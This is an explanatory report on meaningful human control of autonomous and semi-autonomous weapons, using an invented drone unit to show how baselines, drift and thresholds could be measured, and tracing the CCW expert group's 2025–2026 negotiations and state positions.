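# Meaningful human control of weapons: setting a baseline and deciding when a system has drifted too far

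## What do human control and drift mean for a weapons system?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, and not only software, decide on the use of force, with enough knowledge, time and power to make the decision theirs. It concerns weapons whose software can find, follow or attack targets, such as armed drones, homing missiles and the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Campaigners coined the term in 2013. States have since discussed the demand mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which deals with autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The wording they have accepted there remains contested.

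A state that accepts the demand for meaningful human control still has to apply it to particular weapons, and weapons change after they enter service. An army may approve a drone when its software is accurate and its operators check every target carefully. Two years later, it may be flying the drone with altered software and tired crews, over a different kind of terrain. The army can lose meaningful control this way without anyone deciding to give it up. Drift is a gradual departure from the approved conditions, without anyone having reviewed and approved the change.

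### One attack, from detection to strike

In a hypothetical drone unit, software proposes targets and an operator approves or rejects each one. Before a flight, a commander decides whether to use the drone, over which area, for how long and against what kind of target. During the flight, the drone's cameras pick up an object. The software tracks the object, classifies it (say, as a military truck) and shows it on the operator's screen as a target proposal. The operator compares the picture with the orders and whatever else the unit knows about the place, then approves or rejects the proposal. After an approval, the software may time the shot and steer the munition to the truck. The operator can still call off the attack for some seconds, provided the radio link holds and the munition can turn away. Afterwards, someone reviews the recording.

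People decide at two points here, when the commander gives the order and when the operator approves. While the software searches and tracks, the operator only supervises. Between release and impact, the operator can only stop the attack.

### Who selects the target

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, provides workable definitions. They depend on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention in those tasks. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the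 shot and guide the munition to the target, but the operator must decide which targets to attack. The invented drone is therefore semi-autonomous, even though software performs nearly all of its tasks.

The Department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not the whole class of tanks of a certain model. An operator who approves an attack on one formation has therefore selected the targets. If the operator instead approves attacks on any tank of that model, the software selects the targets and the weapon is working as an autonomous weapon.

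Very little engineering may separate a drone that needs a human to authorise its attacks from one that doesn't. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, quotes a 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence. The note describes a drone much like the invented one. It looks for a type of target, reports what it finds and leaves a human to authorise the attack. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires on its own sensor data without asking anyone, though it expected testing and certification to be slow and expensive.

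Soldiers and journalists more often speak of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can halt it; the Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks and no person can intervene. These phrases are handy but carry little legal weight. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive neither required a human in the loop nor used that phrase.

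It is also easy to mislabel a weapon, because the right label depends on what the weapon does when the operator does nothing. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, imagined a drone whose software predicts that an enemy vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator receives a request to authorise a strike and is still deliberating when, with one second of good firing conditions left, the drone fires and six noncombatants die. On paper, the operator could have refused the request. But the drone was able to fire without an answer, so under the Pentagon's definitions it was an autonomous weapon and its operator was on the loop at best.

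Human Rights Watch (2016) drew the line differently, describing fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. That builds the disputed standard into the definition. A drone whose operator approves every proposal without reading it would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but arguably fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no consensus on what "autonomous weapons" means.

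### Why a person in the loop may control nothing

The loop phrases describe where a person sits in a sequence of steps, but not whether that person understands the proposal, has time to doubt it or would ever refuse. Article 36 (2015) insisted in a parliamentary briefing that control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from the same premise, that someone who presses "fire" when the computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

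Several ordinary things can produce such an operator. The software may work faster than a person can think, especially when one person watches many drones. A drone may also circle for hours before anything happens, and people get bored. Trabucco suggests that screen design matters too, because an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent probability that the target is an enemy than to the equivalent 5 percent probability that it is not. She presents this as a plausible worry and reports no experiment. If a different layout would have reversed the decision, it is unclear whose decision it was.

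International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, largely determines what the operator should judge. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by verifying the target and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

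Software that recognises trucks well handles only part of distinction. The truck may be parked beside a clinic, or a bus may have pulled up next to it since the drone took its picture. Article 36 noted that nobody can state in advance where the tipping point between harm and advantage lies, so someone has to make a moral judgement in each case. A target proposal can therefore be wrong even when the software has identified the object correctly. For the same reason, a wrong engagement means an attack on an object that the unit should not have attacked under the orders and law in force, whatever the cause of the mistake.

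### Where the phrase came from

Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) announced the paper on 23 April 2013, as the organisation hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The British government had just told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 welcomed the pledge and asked what it excluded. A human sets some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone could cover almost anything. The word "meaningful" marked what still needed to be defined.

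The organisation began to define the phrase by asking for three things in each individual attack. Operators and planners should have adequate information about the target area, why each target was proposed and the likely effects of the weapon. A person should start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack should answer for the outcome. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase soon spread without the reference to individual attacks, so some speakers meant control over weapon systems, others control over certain functions of a weapon, and others control over each attack.

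Trabucco thinks the debate dwells too much on the operator. She argues that people also exercise judgement when programmers design the software and when planners decide whether to send the weapon to an empty desert or a city, and that requiring an operator to approve every attack gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. She adds that the law of armed conflict requires lawful results but nowhere expressly requires human control. Roff and Moyes agree that control has to begin with design, but they deny that earlier decisions can replace a judgement about the particular attack. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which addresses its duty of precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States can and do dispute that inference. Roff and Moyes's practical argument is stronger than Trabucco's, at least where civilians may be near,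 because neither the programmer nor the planner can know whether, for example, a bus will be near the target at the time of the attack.

### From a demand to a measurement

A state that accepts the demand for meaningful human control and wants to hold a weapon to it must distinguish two levels of control that people often confuse. The minimum standard is the least human control a state may accept when approving any weapon. The baseline is the recorded level of human control and system performance at which the state approved a particular weapon. The baseline can be well above the minimum, but after a careless approval it can be below it, so a weapon that performs exactly as recorded may still be unacceptable.

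Drift is a departure from the baseline. Some drift is harmless, so a state also needs a threshold, the amount of drift at which a specified action, such as a review or a suspension, becomes compulsory. A sensible threshold requires action before control falls to the minimum standard. The state needs that minimum as well because reviewers could otherwise accept each year's slightly weaker performance as the new baseline, and control could decline steadily while the yearly drift always looked small.

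The invented unit's baseline comes from tests before approval, in which 4% of target proposals were wrong and operators rejected 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If every approved proposal leads to an attack, 1,000 proposals turn out as follows.

| Invented unit, per 1,000 proposals | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposes | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Operators reject | 48 | 32 | 80 |
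| Unit attacks | 912 | 8 | 920 |

The calculation behind the last row is short:

wrong engagements = proposals × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that operators approve = 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.20 = 8.

Eight wrong engagements in 920 attacks is a little under 1%. The baseline records only what the state knew and accepted, so whether that rate is tolerable must be judged separately. The record would also contain the limits of use: the target types, area, duration and number of attacks for which the state tested and approved the weapon. In this example, the unit's approval covers military vehicles in open country.

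The two rejection rates should be read together, because the difference between them shows whether operators can tell wrong proposals from right ones. Operators who reject 80% of wrong proposals and only 5% of right ones are telling them apart. Operators who decided by coin toss would reject the same share of both. If operators approved everything, there would still be a human in the loop, but all 40 wrong proposals would become wrong engagements, as many as if the drone fired by itself.

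### Four kinds of drift

The software's performance can drift. An update may improve performance on one type of vehicle and worsen it on another, or a camera may degrade. If the share of wrong proposals in the invented unit rises from 4% to 6% and the operators still catch the same share of them, they face 60 wrong proposals per 1,000 and approve 12 of them.

The operator's judgement can also drift. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and months of mostly correct proposals give operators reason to check less carefully. Real cases of this are on record. If the unit's operators come to reject only 60% of wrong proposals, 16 of the original 40 get through, even though the software hasn't changed.

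These two kinds of drift can hide each other. For example, an update might halve the share of wrong proposals to 2%, while operators, trusting the better software, catch 60% of them instead of 80%. The unit would still have 8 wrong engagements per 1,000 proposals. A commander who watched only the outcomes would see no change, although the operators would be missing wrong proposals at twice the rate they did at approval. This is a reason to record the software's error rate and the operators' rejection rates separately.

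In the third kind of drift, the weapon stays the same but the conditions of use change. The invented unit's approval covers open country, but the front moves, and after some weeks its drones are flying over villages full of farm lorries. The software and crew haven't changed, but the baseline figures no longer describe how they perform. According to the British doctrine note that Article 36 quoted, a degree of autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets are easy to distinguish and there is little clutter, but was expected to be of little help in crowded urban and coastal areas. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose, for example with decoys.

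The rules can also drift as people reinterpret them, and Roff and Moyes warned that this could happen to the word "attack". Lawyers accept that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but nobody has fixed how far apart the objects may be or how long the attack may last. If new technology encourages commanders to read the word more and more broadly, each human judgement will cover more violence, and the commander will know less about each place where a munition lands. Roff and Moyes called this "a progressive dilution of the law". The invented unit might start with one approval per vehicle, then let one approval cover a column, which the Pentagon's definition of a specific target group would allow. A few months later, one approval might cover any military vehicle that uses a certain road that day. The unit's papers would still describe a semi-autonomous weapon, but the operator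 would no longer select the targets.

The Pentagon's directive covers some of this. It requires monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to identify when changes in design or operating environment call for new tests. For autonomous weapons that need approval from senior officials, those officials must also verify, before the weapon enters service, that a monitoring regime covers changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". The directive also requires operator training and periodic review of that training. It does not explicitly require anyone to measure whether operators in the field still catch wrong proposals, and it sets no numerical limit on drift.

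### Changes that somebody decided

If a government lowers the level of human control on purpose, the change is not drift, because someone with authority made the decision and can be asked to defend it. The decision may still be bad or even unlawful. The Pentagon's procedure for autonomous weapons illustrates how a change can become a deliberate decision. A modified version needs a new senior review before development and another before it enters service if it differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures. Weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use, like the invented drone, are exempt from that senior review, but they still require legal review and testing.

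Rules can change by decision too. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), published in June, the president gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the autonomy directive, with a review every year after that. The order is public, so people can see who is responsible for the change.

A less clear case came to light the same month, when Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The revised text describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates a move to human on the loop, in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select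 or strike targets on its own. The doctrine is also a statement about future systems, and doesn't prove anything about how any present weapon works. The Joint Staff described the revision as the product of a process lasting several years, so officials reviewed and approved it, and by the definition used here it is not drift. But for a legislator or an ally who knew only the previous edition, there is little practical difference between this revision and drift. An outsider who finds that operators now monitor what they once initiated needs a dated record of approval to tell whether someone decided on the change or it came about without a decision.

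## What level of human control have states accepted so far?

The parties to the CCW have agreed that people must exercise judgement and some form of control when they use autonomous weapons. They haven't agreed how much, and the agreement isn't legally binding. It also doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons whose users choose the targets, such as the invented unit's drones.

The agreed text is part of the final report of the GGE, which finished three years of drafting on 5 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus, and said the text was not yet public. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, now lists the final report on its page for the meeting. No copy of the adopted wording was found, so the account below relies on statements the group's chair and delegates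 made at the meeting and on Human Rights Watch's reporting about the cuts.

### The draft of December 2025

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, guided the talks with a rolling text, a draft that he revised between sessions. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, collected the wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The delegates kept the usual condition that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

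According to the draft's central clause, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, and with IHL in particular. The phrase lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances, so a gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea could need less than a drone over a town. The draft doesn't define the phrase further, but it gives an open-ended list of measures states should use to secure such control.

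If the invented drone unit stopped asking its operator and let the software attack military vehicles by itself, the unit would need, under the draft, a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations and pays due regard to ethical considerations. The people responsible would have to be able to anticipate and control the drone's effects, for instance by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The software would not be allowed to change the mission's parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the flight. The unit would have to be able to deactivate the drone in time, or the drone would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The drone would also have to stay inside a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

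These measures cover the right quantities but set no values for them. A commander who allowed a drone 200 attacks in thirty days across a whole province would still have limited the number, duration and area. The draft is useful, however, because it includes most of the limits of use that an army would have to record in a baseline.

The draft's prohibitions are firmer. It bans the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires in the circumstances. That rule could stop the commander from using the drone across the province. If the drone might meet farm lorries in any of fifty villages and nobody can foresee which ones it will mistake for military trucks, the state may not use it there, even if the form has been filled in correctly.

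Under other clauses, states should test the weapon (including in realistic simulations), train its operators, give them understandable interfaces, and prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". States must also have internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have violated IHL.

In this version, the chair moved the clause on human judgement and control from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on the talks. The move made the clause look like an addition to the law, which several states did not want, and a dispute over this followed later.

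### What changed by September 2026

The text first grew stronger in one respect. The draft final report of July 2026, which carried over the chair's rolling text of 5 June, required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, predictable means that a commander can foresee how the weapon will behave, and reliable means that the commander can count on it to behave that way. Traceable means that investigators can reconstruct what happened, and explainable means that someone can find out why the software picked a target. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as a guardian of IHL, supported this requirement. The ICRC saw it as a practical form of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, because nobody can limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour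 they cannot predict.

The ICRC complained that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military however they are used. The December draft had said "military objects", which the ICRC considered an earlier form of the same restriction.

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revision. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript of that session, records his explanation to the delegates. He had deleted the paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it belongs in treaties, and he thought that "should" would weaken duties that states already have.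 Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Some delegations also objected to another paragraph because its terms were neither agreed in IHL nor understood by everyone in the same way. He kept that paragraph and tried to meet the objection by spelling out what the terms meant. The terms were apparently the July draft's four requirements, since Armenia praised the revision for its safeguards on reliability.

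Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The negotiating states also cut ethical considerations and references to design and development, and narrowed the applicable law from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on such changes. The chair's own summary sounds more favourable. It appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. He listed a requirement of control and human judgement, measures that specify how people exercise them, and a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects can be understood.

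| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report, as far as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Law to be complied with | International law, in particular IHL | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard within the chain of command | Cut |
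| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures apply to both | References cut |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States to refrain, with narrow exceptions | Paragraph deleted on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | In the drafts of June and July 2026, then cut |
| Understanding of effects | States should ensure it through testing and training | Effects must be capable of being understood |

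Human Rights Watch measured the cuts against the summer's draft. The December text also lacked the four technical terms, but it included ethics, design and development, so only the loss of those three weakens the text compared with December.

The difference over applicable law may be larger than it looks. According to a United Nations transcript of the same session, Panama pointed out that IHL is not the only law that applies in armed conflict. Human rights law may still have a place in the adopted wording if the chair's phrase reflects that wording, but not if Human Rights Watch's description is exact.

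The word order of the standard also matters. "Human" can cover both nouns in "human judgement and control", but in "control and human judgement", control might consist of a geographic fence in the software or a timer that ends the mission. These are useful controls on where and for how long a drone attacks, but they don't determine whether a particular lorry is a lawful target. The British delegation preferred "control and human judgement" because, in its view, that order better reflects how the law interacts with these weapons. Human Rights Watch had asked in its statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that the text link "human" to both words.

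The surviving requirement of understanding has a similar gap. The chair explained on 3 September that nobody can guarantee that people understand a weapon, only that it can be understood. That is a fair drafting point, but the requirement by itself could be met by giving operators a thorough manual, even if they never read it.

### Which weapons the text covers

All of this applies only to weapons that fit the group's characterisation, the working description that sets the scope of the text. The December draft described a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits that description if a person only sets the parameters of the target. The 2026 drafts added an exclusion for a weapon when the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific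 target, or specific group of targets, it is to engage.

Much then depends on what counts as a specific group. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, the ICRC feared that a reader could take the phrase to mean "tanks in general". The text would then not cover a munition that a commander sends against tanks and that picks its own tank. Pakistan explained that militaries define groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group counted as specific, the exclusion would undo the rule. The text would not cover munitions that are released against a category of objects, over a wide area and a long time, and that choose what to hit. These weapons had worried the negotiating group from the start.

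The ICRC wanted to write "group of specific targets" instead, so that each object in the group had to be specific. The chair had said when opening the discussion that he deliberately avoided that order because it would make the word "group" unnecessary. Russia had also rejected it, fearing that a whole group could then count as one target and nobody would have to acquire each object in it. Pakistan preferred to drop groups, but offered to accept them if the record stated that characteristics alone do not make a group specific.

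Pakistan largely got that record in a United Nations transcript of 4 September, in which the chair sets out the understanding on which the group had proceeded. On that understanding, a specific group of targets is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they identified. If people choose only a category or class and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon remains within the characterisation. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction between a formation and a class. The chair's statement has less weight than agreed wording would, but no delegation disputed it when he invited comments.

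He also recorded the understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so what a weapon was designed for and its primary function don't matter. The group had considered proposals to make purpose and function count but had not adopted them. Selling a drone as semi-autonomous therefore doesn't take it outside the text if it can find and attack targets by itself.

Applied to the invented drone unit, these understandings give the following results.

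| What the operator of the invented drone does | Who chooses each vehicle | Does the text cover the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves one truck | Operator | No |
| Approves a column that the unit has identified | Operator, as a group | No |
| Approves any military vehicle on a certain road that day | Software | Yes |
| Approves each truck, while a mode that needs no approval stays switched off | Operator | Unclear |

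The change in the third row requires no new hardware and perhaps no new software. The unit only has to change what one approval covers to bring the weapon within the text's scope. The measures on duration, area and deactivation then apply, although nobody had to consider them when the army approved the weapon.

The last row is hard because the description depends on what the weapon can do, while the exclusion depends on what people do in an attack. If capability decides, the army must apply the text's measures to every drone with an autonomous mode, even when that mode is off. If the exclusion applies attack by attack, the text may cover a drone in one attack but not in the next, depending on its settings. The chair said that the use of any system with the described capability brings it within the characterisation, which favours the first reading, but the wording of the exclusion favours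 the second. Under either reading, an army needs to know which mode each drone was in during each attack, and who changed it. Trabucco's hypothetical drone, which fires when its operator has not answered, is covered under both readings because nobody determined the target.

A more serious gap is that the exclusion still applies when the operator approves every proposal. That operator determines the specific target, at least on paper, and the exclusion as Italy read it out on 31 August does not require that the operator looked, understood or had time to refuse. The invented unit's rejection rate for wrong proposals could fall from 80% to zero and the unit would remain outside the text. The draft clause on automation bias would not apply to it either, although operators who only accept or refuse a machine's proposals are especially exposed to that bias. France defended the exclusion by pointing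 out that IHL still governs weapons outside the text. That is true, but IHL already governed them before the talks began, so the talks have added nothing on this point.

States also disagreed over whether lethality should limit the scope of the description. The United States wanted to describe weapons that engage a target "with lethal force", and Russia wanted to add that the engagement causes death to a person, because the group's mandate refers to lethal weapons. Under Russia's wording, a drone that destroys empty trucks might have fallen outside the description. France replied that IHL does not define lethality. Under the earlier December draft, a weapon fit the description even if it was used only to damage objects, and the chair's closing explanation supports the same reading.

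### Why states want different things

Türkiye's objections were partly legal. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of the modern law on attacks, and it did not want a technical document to impose that treaty's duties indirectly. A text full of "must" might later serve as evidence of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. Custom requires both consistent practice and a belief among states that the practice is a legal duty, and Türkiye argued that most of the obligations under discussion had not met that threshold. It also objected on military grounds that a weapon may need some autonomy to finish its mission or protect itself when an enemy jams the radio link or attacks the software. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing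 IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

Russia went further at the preparatory meeting in September. It said that existing law applies in full, that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. It called human control important, but said that states should decide on its forms and methods. That condition leaves little room for a common minimum, because if each state chooses what counts as control, no state can say that another has too little.

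The US delegate said on 3 September that the text must state existing law correctly and clearly mark anything that is not law, because the states in the room are party to different treaties. He had few complaints about the structure of prohibitions and regulations. The demand for accuracy is reasonable for sentences meant to describe the law, but it is a much weaker reason to object to a recommendation, which is not. The United States, like Russia, opposes a new binding instrument and regards existing law as sufficient.

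The ICRC thinks that existing law is not enough, and asks for two additions in particular. The first is a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that if someone develops these weapons, police forces might use them, and states and armed groups might acquire and misuse them. The second addition would restore the restriction to military objectives by nature. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but it may be taking children home in the afternoon, and a weapon that received its target description in the morning may not detect the change. A tank's status is far less likely to change. For the invented unit, such a restriction would support an approval that covers armoured vehicles but not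 requisitioned lorries.

Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones are widely used, urged the group to treat judgement and control as means of protecting civilians and complying with IHL, not as absolutes. It added that any instrument's effectiveness would be limited by states' readiness to accept it. The African Group supported human judgement that comes before control and informs it, but did not want the measures to constrain lawful development and acquisition. These positions lie between those of the objectors and the campaigners and are easy to overlook, but a later agreement will probably need them.

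Austria wants negotiations on a protocol. It argued that if every state interprets the law for itself, the differences will undermine it, and that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve what the group failed to resolve in its last week. It said the result was well below its expectations, and blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute.

The campaigners made a similar calculation. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, recommended in *Box IV* (2026) deleting the words that separated the draft's testing and review measures from states' legal obligations, so that a treaty could make the measures binding. On 31 August, it told the group that the draft elements would be only "a bare minimum" even if they became rules. Human Rights Watch said on 1 September that anything less than the draft as it stood would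 undo years of progress. The group then adopted a weaker text than the one the coalition had defended, and Human Rights Watch called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. This was an understandable retreat, because under the consensus rule the alternative was probably no agreed text.

### Majorities and the consensus rule

The group sent its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. It recommended that the conference endorse the elements without prejudging what kind of instrument, if any, they will become, so an endorsement would not turn them into law. It also recommended that the conference decide by consensus how the group's work continues.

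Supporters of a treaty are in the majority. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. According to Human Rights Watch, the count had reached 76 by the end of the session, including 70 parties, more than half of the CCW's membership. Jones of Stop Killer Robots reported that 156 states voted for a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. But the General Assembly cannot bind its members to a treaty, and one determined objector can keep the CCW from opening negotiations even if a majority wants them.

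At the preparatory meeting, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China wanted a mutually acceptable mandate reached by consensus, and Britain wanted one with broad support. None of these proposals would by itself commit states to more human control than they have already accepted, but a negotiating mandate would oblige the objectors to say which measures they could accept as law.

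### American and British standards

Until states agree on more, national rules set the standard that operators must meet. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so an American version of the invented drone unit would have to comply from the first day. The GGE's text would not apply until the software began to choose the targets. The directive also requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. Weapons that can't do so must stop or request further instructions.

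"Appropriate" in the directive serves much the same purpose as "context-appropriate" in the GGE's draft. It allows one policy to cover a ship's defensive gun and a drone over a village, and it lets the people who design, review and use the weapon decide how much judgement each case needs. The directive also requires that the weapon be designed to allow people to exercise judgement. An operator who has a good screen, enough time and a working abort button, but who approves everything anyway, may therefore be using a weapon that fully complies. The directive separately requires operators to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. In principle this covers the careless operator, but it gives commanders no numerical threshold for identifying one.

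The directive's wording may also change. In June 2026 the White House allowed 90 days to update it, and that period ended in September, so anyone applying the 2023 standard should first check whether a new edition has replaced it.

In Geneva in August 2026, the British delegate said that humans, not systems, exercise judgement and bear legal responsibility, and that states put measures in place to control their systems. He added that the group still had to address how people exercise control and for what purposes. These statements make people responsible for an attack but don't require a person to select each target. A British government could let software choose which vehicles to attack within an area and time set by an officer, and still maintain that the officer had exercised judgement and that the state had the weapon under control. Article 36 had raised the same objection to the British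 pledge of 2013.

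## What must a minimum standard of human control contain?

The words "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" leave the amount of control open, and the GGE's text doesn't cover a drone whose operator approves every target. A minimum for the invented drone unit therefore has to come from researchers who have tried to define what control consists of. Five proposals, published between 2015 and 2022, cover most of the subject. They mainly address autonomous weapons, but their requirements also apply to the drone unit, because an operator who approves each target can still lack the knowledge, time or power to decide. The proposals list what a minimum standard must contain, but none gives numbers for how much is enough.

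### An informed decision

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, starts from weapons that militaries already use. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot knows the target only through sensors and computers, and other computers guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control, so they consider any definition that excludes it unusable.

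They derived three components from cases like this and from campaigners' statements. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The third is that design, testing and training ensure that they can control the weapon effectively. The invented drone would fail if its operator approved trucks by reflex, if the screen left out the clinic next door, or if the army skipped the tests. It would not clearly fail for lack of an abort button, because the three components don't mention intervention after release. That omission makes sense for a missile that flies for seconds, but less sense for a munition that circles for an hour.

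Existing practice is also a lenient standard, since some of it may be bad. In an April 2015 statement to states, CNAS was careful to say that the components describe how people control weapons that aren't autonomous, and it took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

Roff and Moyes ask for more in their 2016 briefing. They list four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
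- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human action and a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Under a minimum standard of human control, a weapon that malfunctions should degrade gracefully rather than fail catastrophically. The operator should be able to query the system about its goals and the reasoning behind its actions. Designers should build the screen for the practical user, "not for an ideal user in a lab". The person who starts an attack must do so while the information about the place is still relevant.

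The hypothetical drone would fail this test if its operator approved an attack on a truck from a picture that was twenty minutes old. It would fail more clearly if it destroyed the truck and then attacked another without being told to. Roff and Moyes rule out any weapon that moves from one attack to the next unless a human orders each attack and judges whether it is legal. They are less strict about how an attack is stopped. Where a weapon works faster than people can react, they accept that another system or process may intervene, so an automatic cut-off might be enough.

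### Limits around the weapon

An operator may know a place well and still be unable to limit an attack there. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. They think the core problem is that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so its user doesn't know which object it will strike, or when or where.

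They propose three groups of measures to reduce this uncertainty or compensate for it. Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets, tasks, area, operating time and effects, and provide for deactivation and fail-safes. Controls on the environment confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates. Controls through human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary. To meet the legal test, the user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in an attack and be able to limit them as IHL requires.

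A weapon fails the standard when no available combination of measures gives its user that certainty. The hypothetical drone might meet the standard over an empty plain, even with a poor radio link, if it were confined to a tight perimeter. Over a village, it might fail even with a perfect link if neither its software nor its operators could tell farm lorries from army trucks.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) sorts what states, organisations and scholars asked for between 2013 and 2021 into five facets, arranged in chronological order, including awareness, weaponeering and context control. Awareness means that whoever decides to deploy the weapon understands it, the setting and how the two interact, much as a mortar officer has to allow for the wind. Weaponeering is the military term for choosing the means to achieve an effect on a target, and it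 includes the power to leave the weapon at the base. Context control covers the weapon's settings, limits on area and time, and perhaps a live link to an operator.

The last two facets, predictability and accountability, follow from the others. A commander who understands the drone and the place, and who has set limits, can foresee roughly what will happen. If she then goes ahead, she can fairly be held accountable for the outcome. This is Kwik's reply to the "accountability gap", the worry that no one can be held accountable for a malfunction because the programmer, who knows the machine, is too remote from the attack and the commander can claim she never foresaw the problem.

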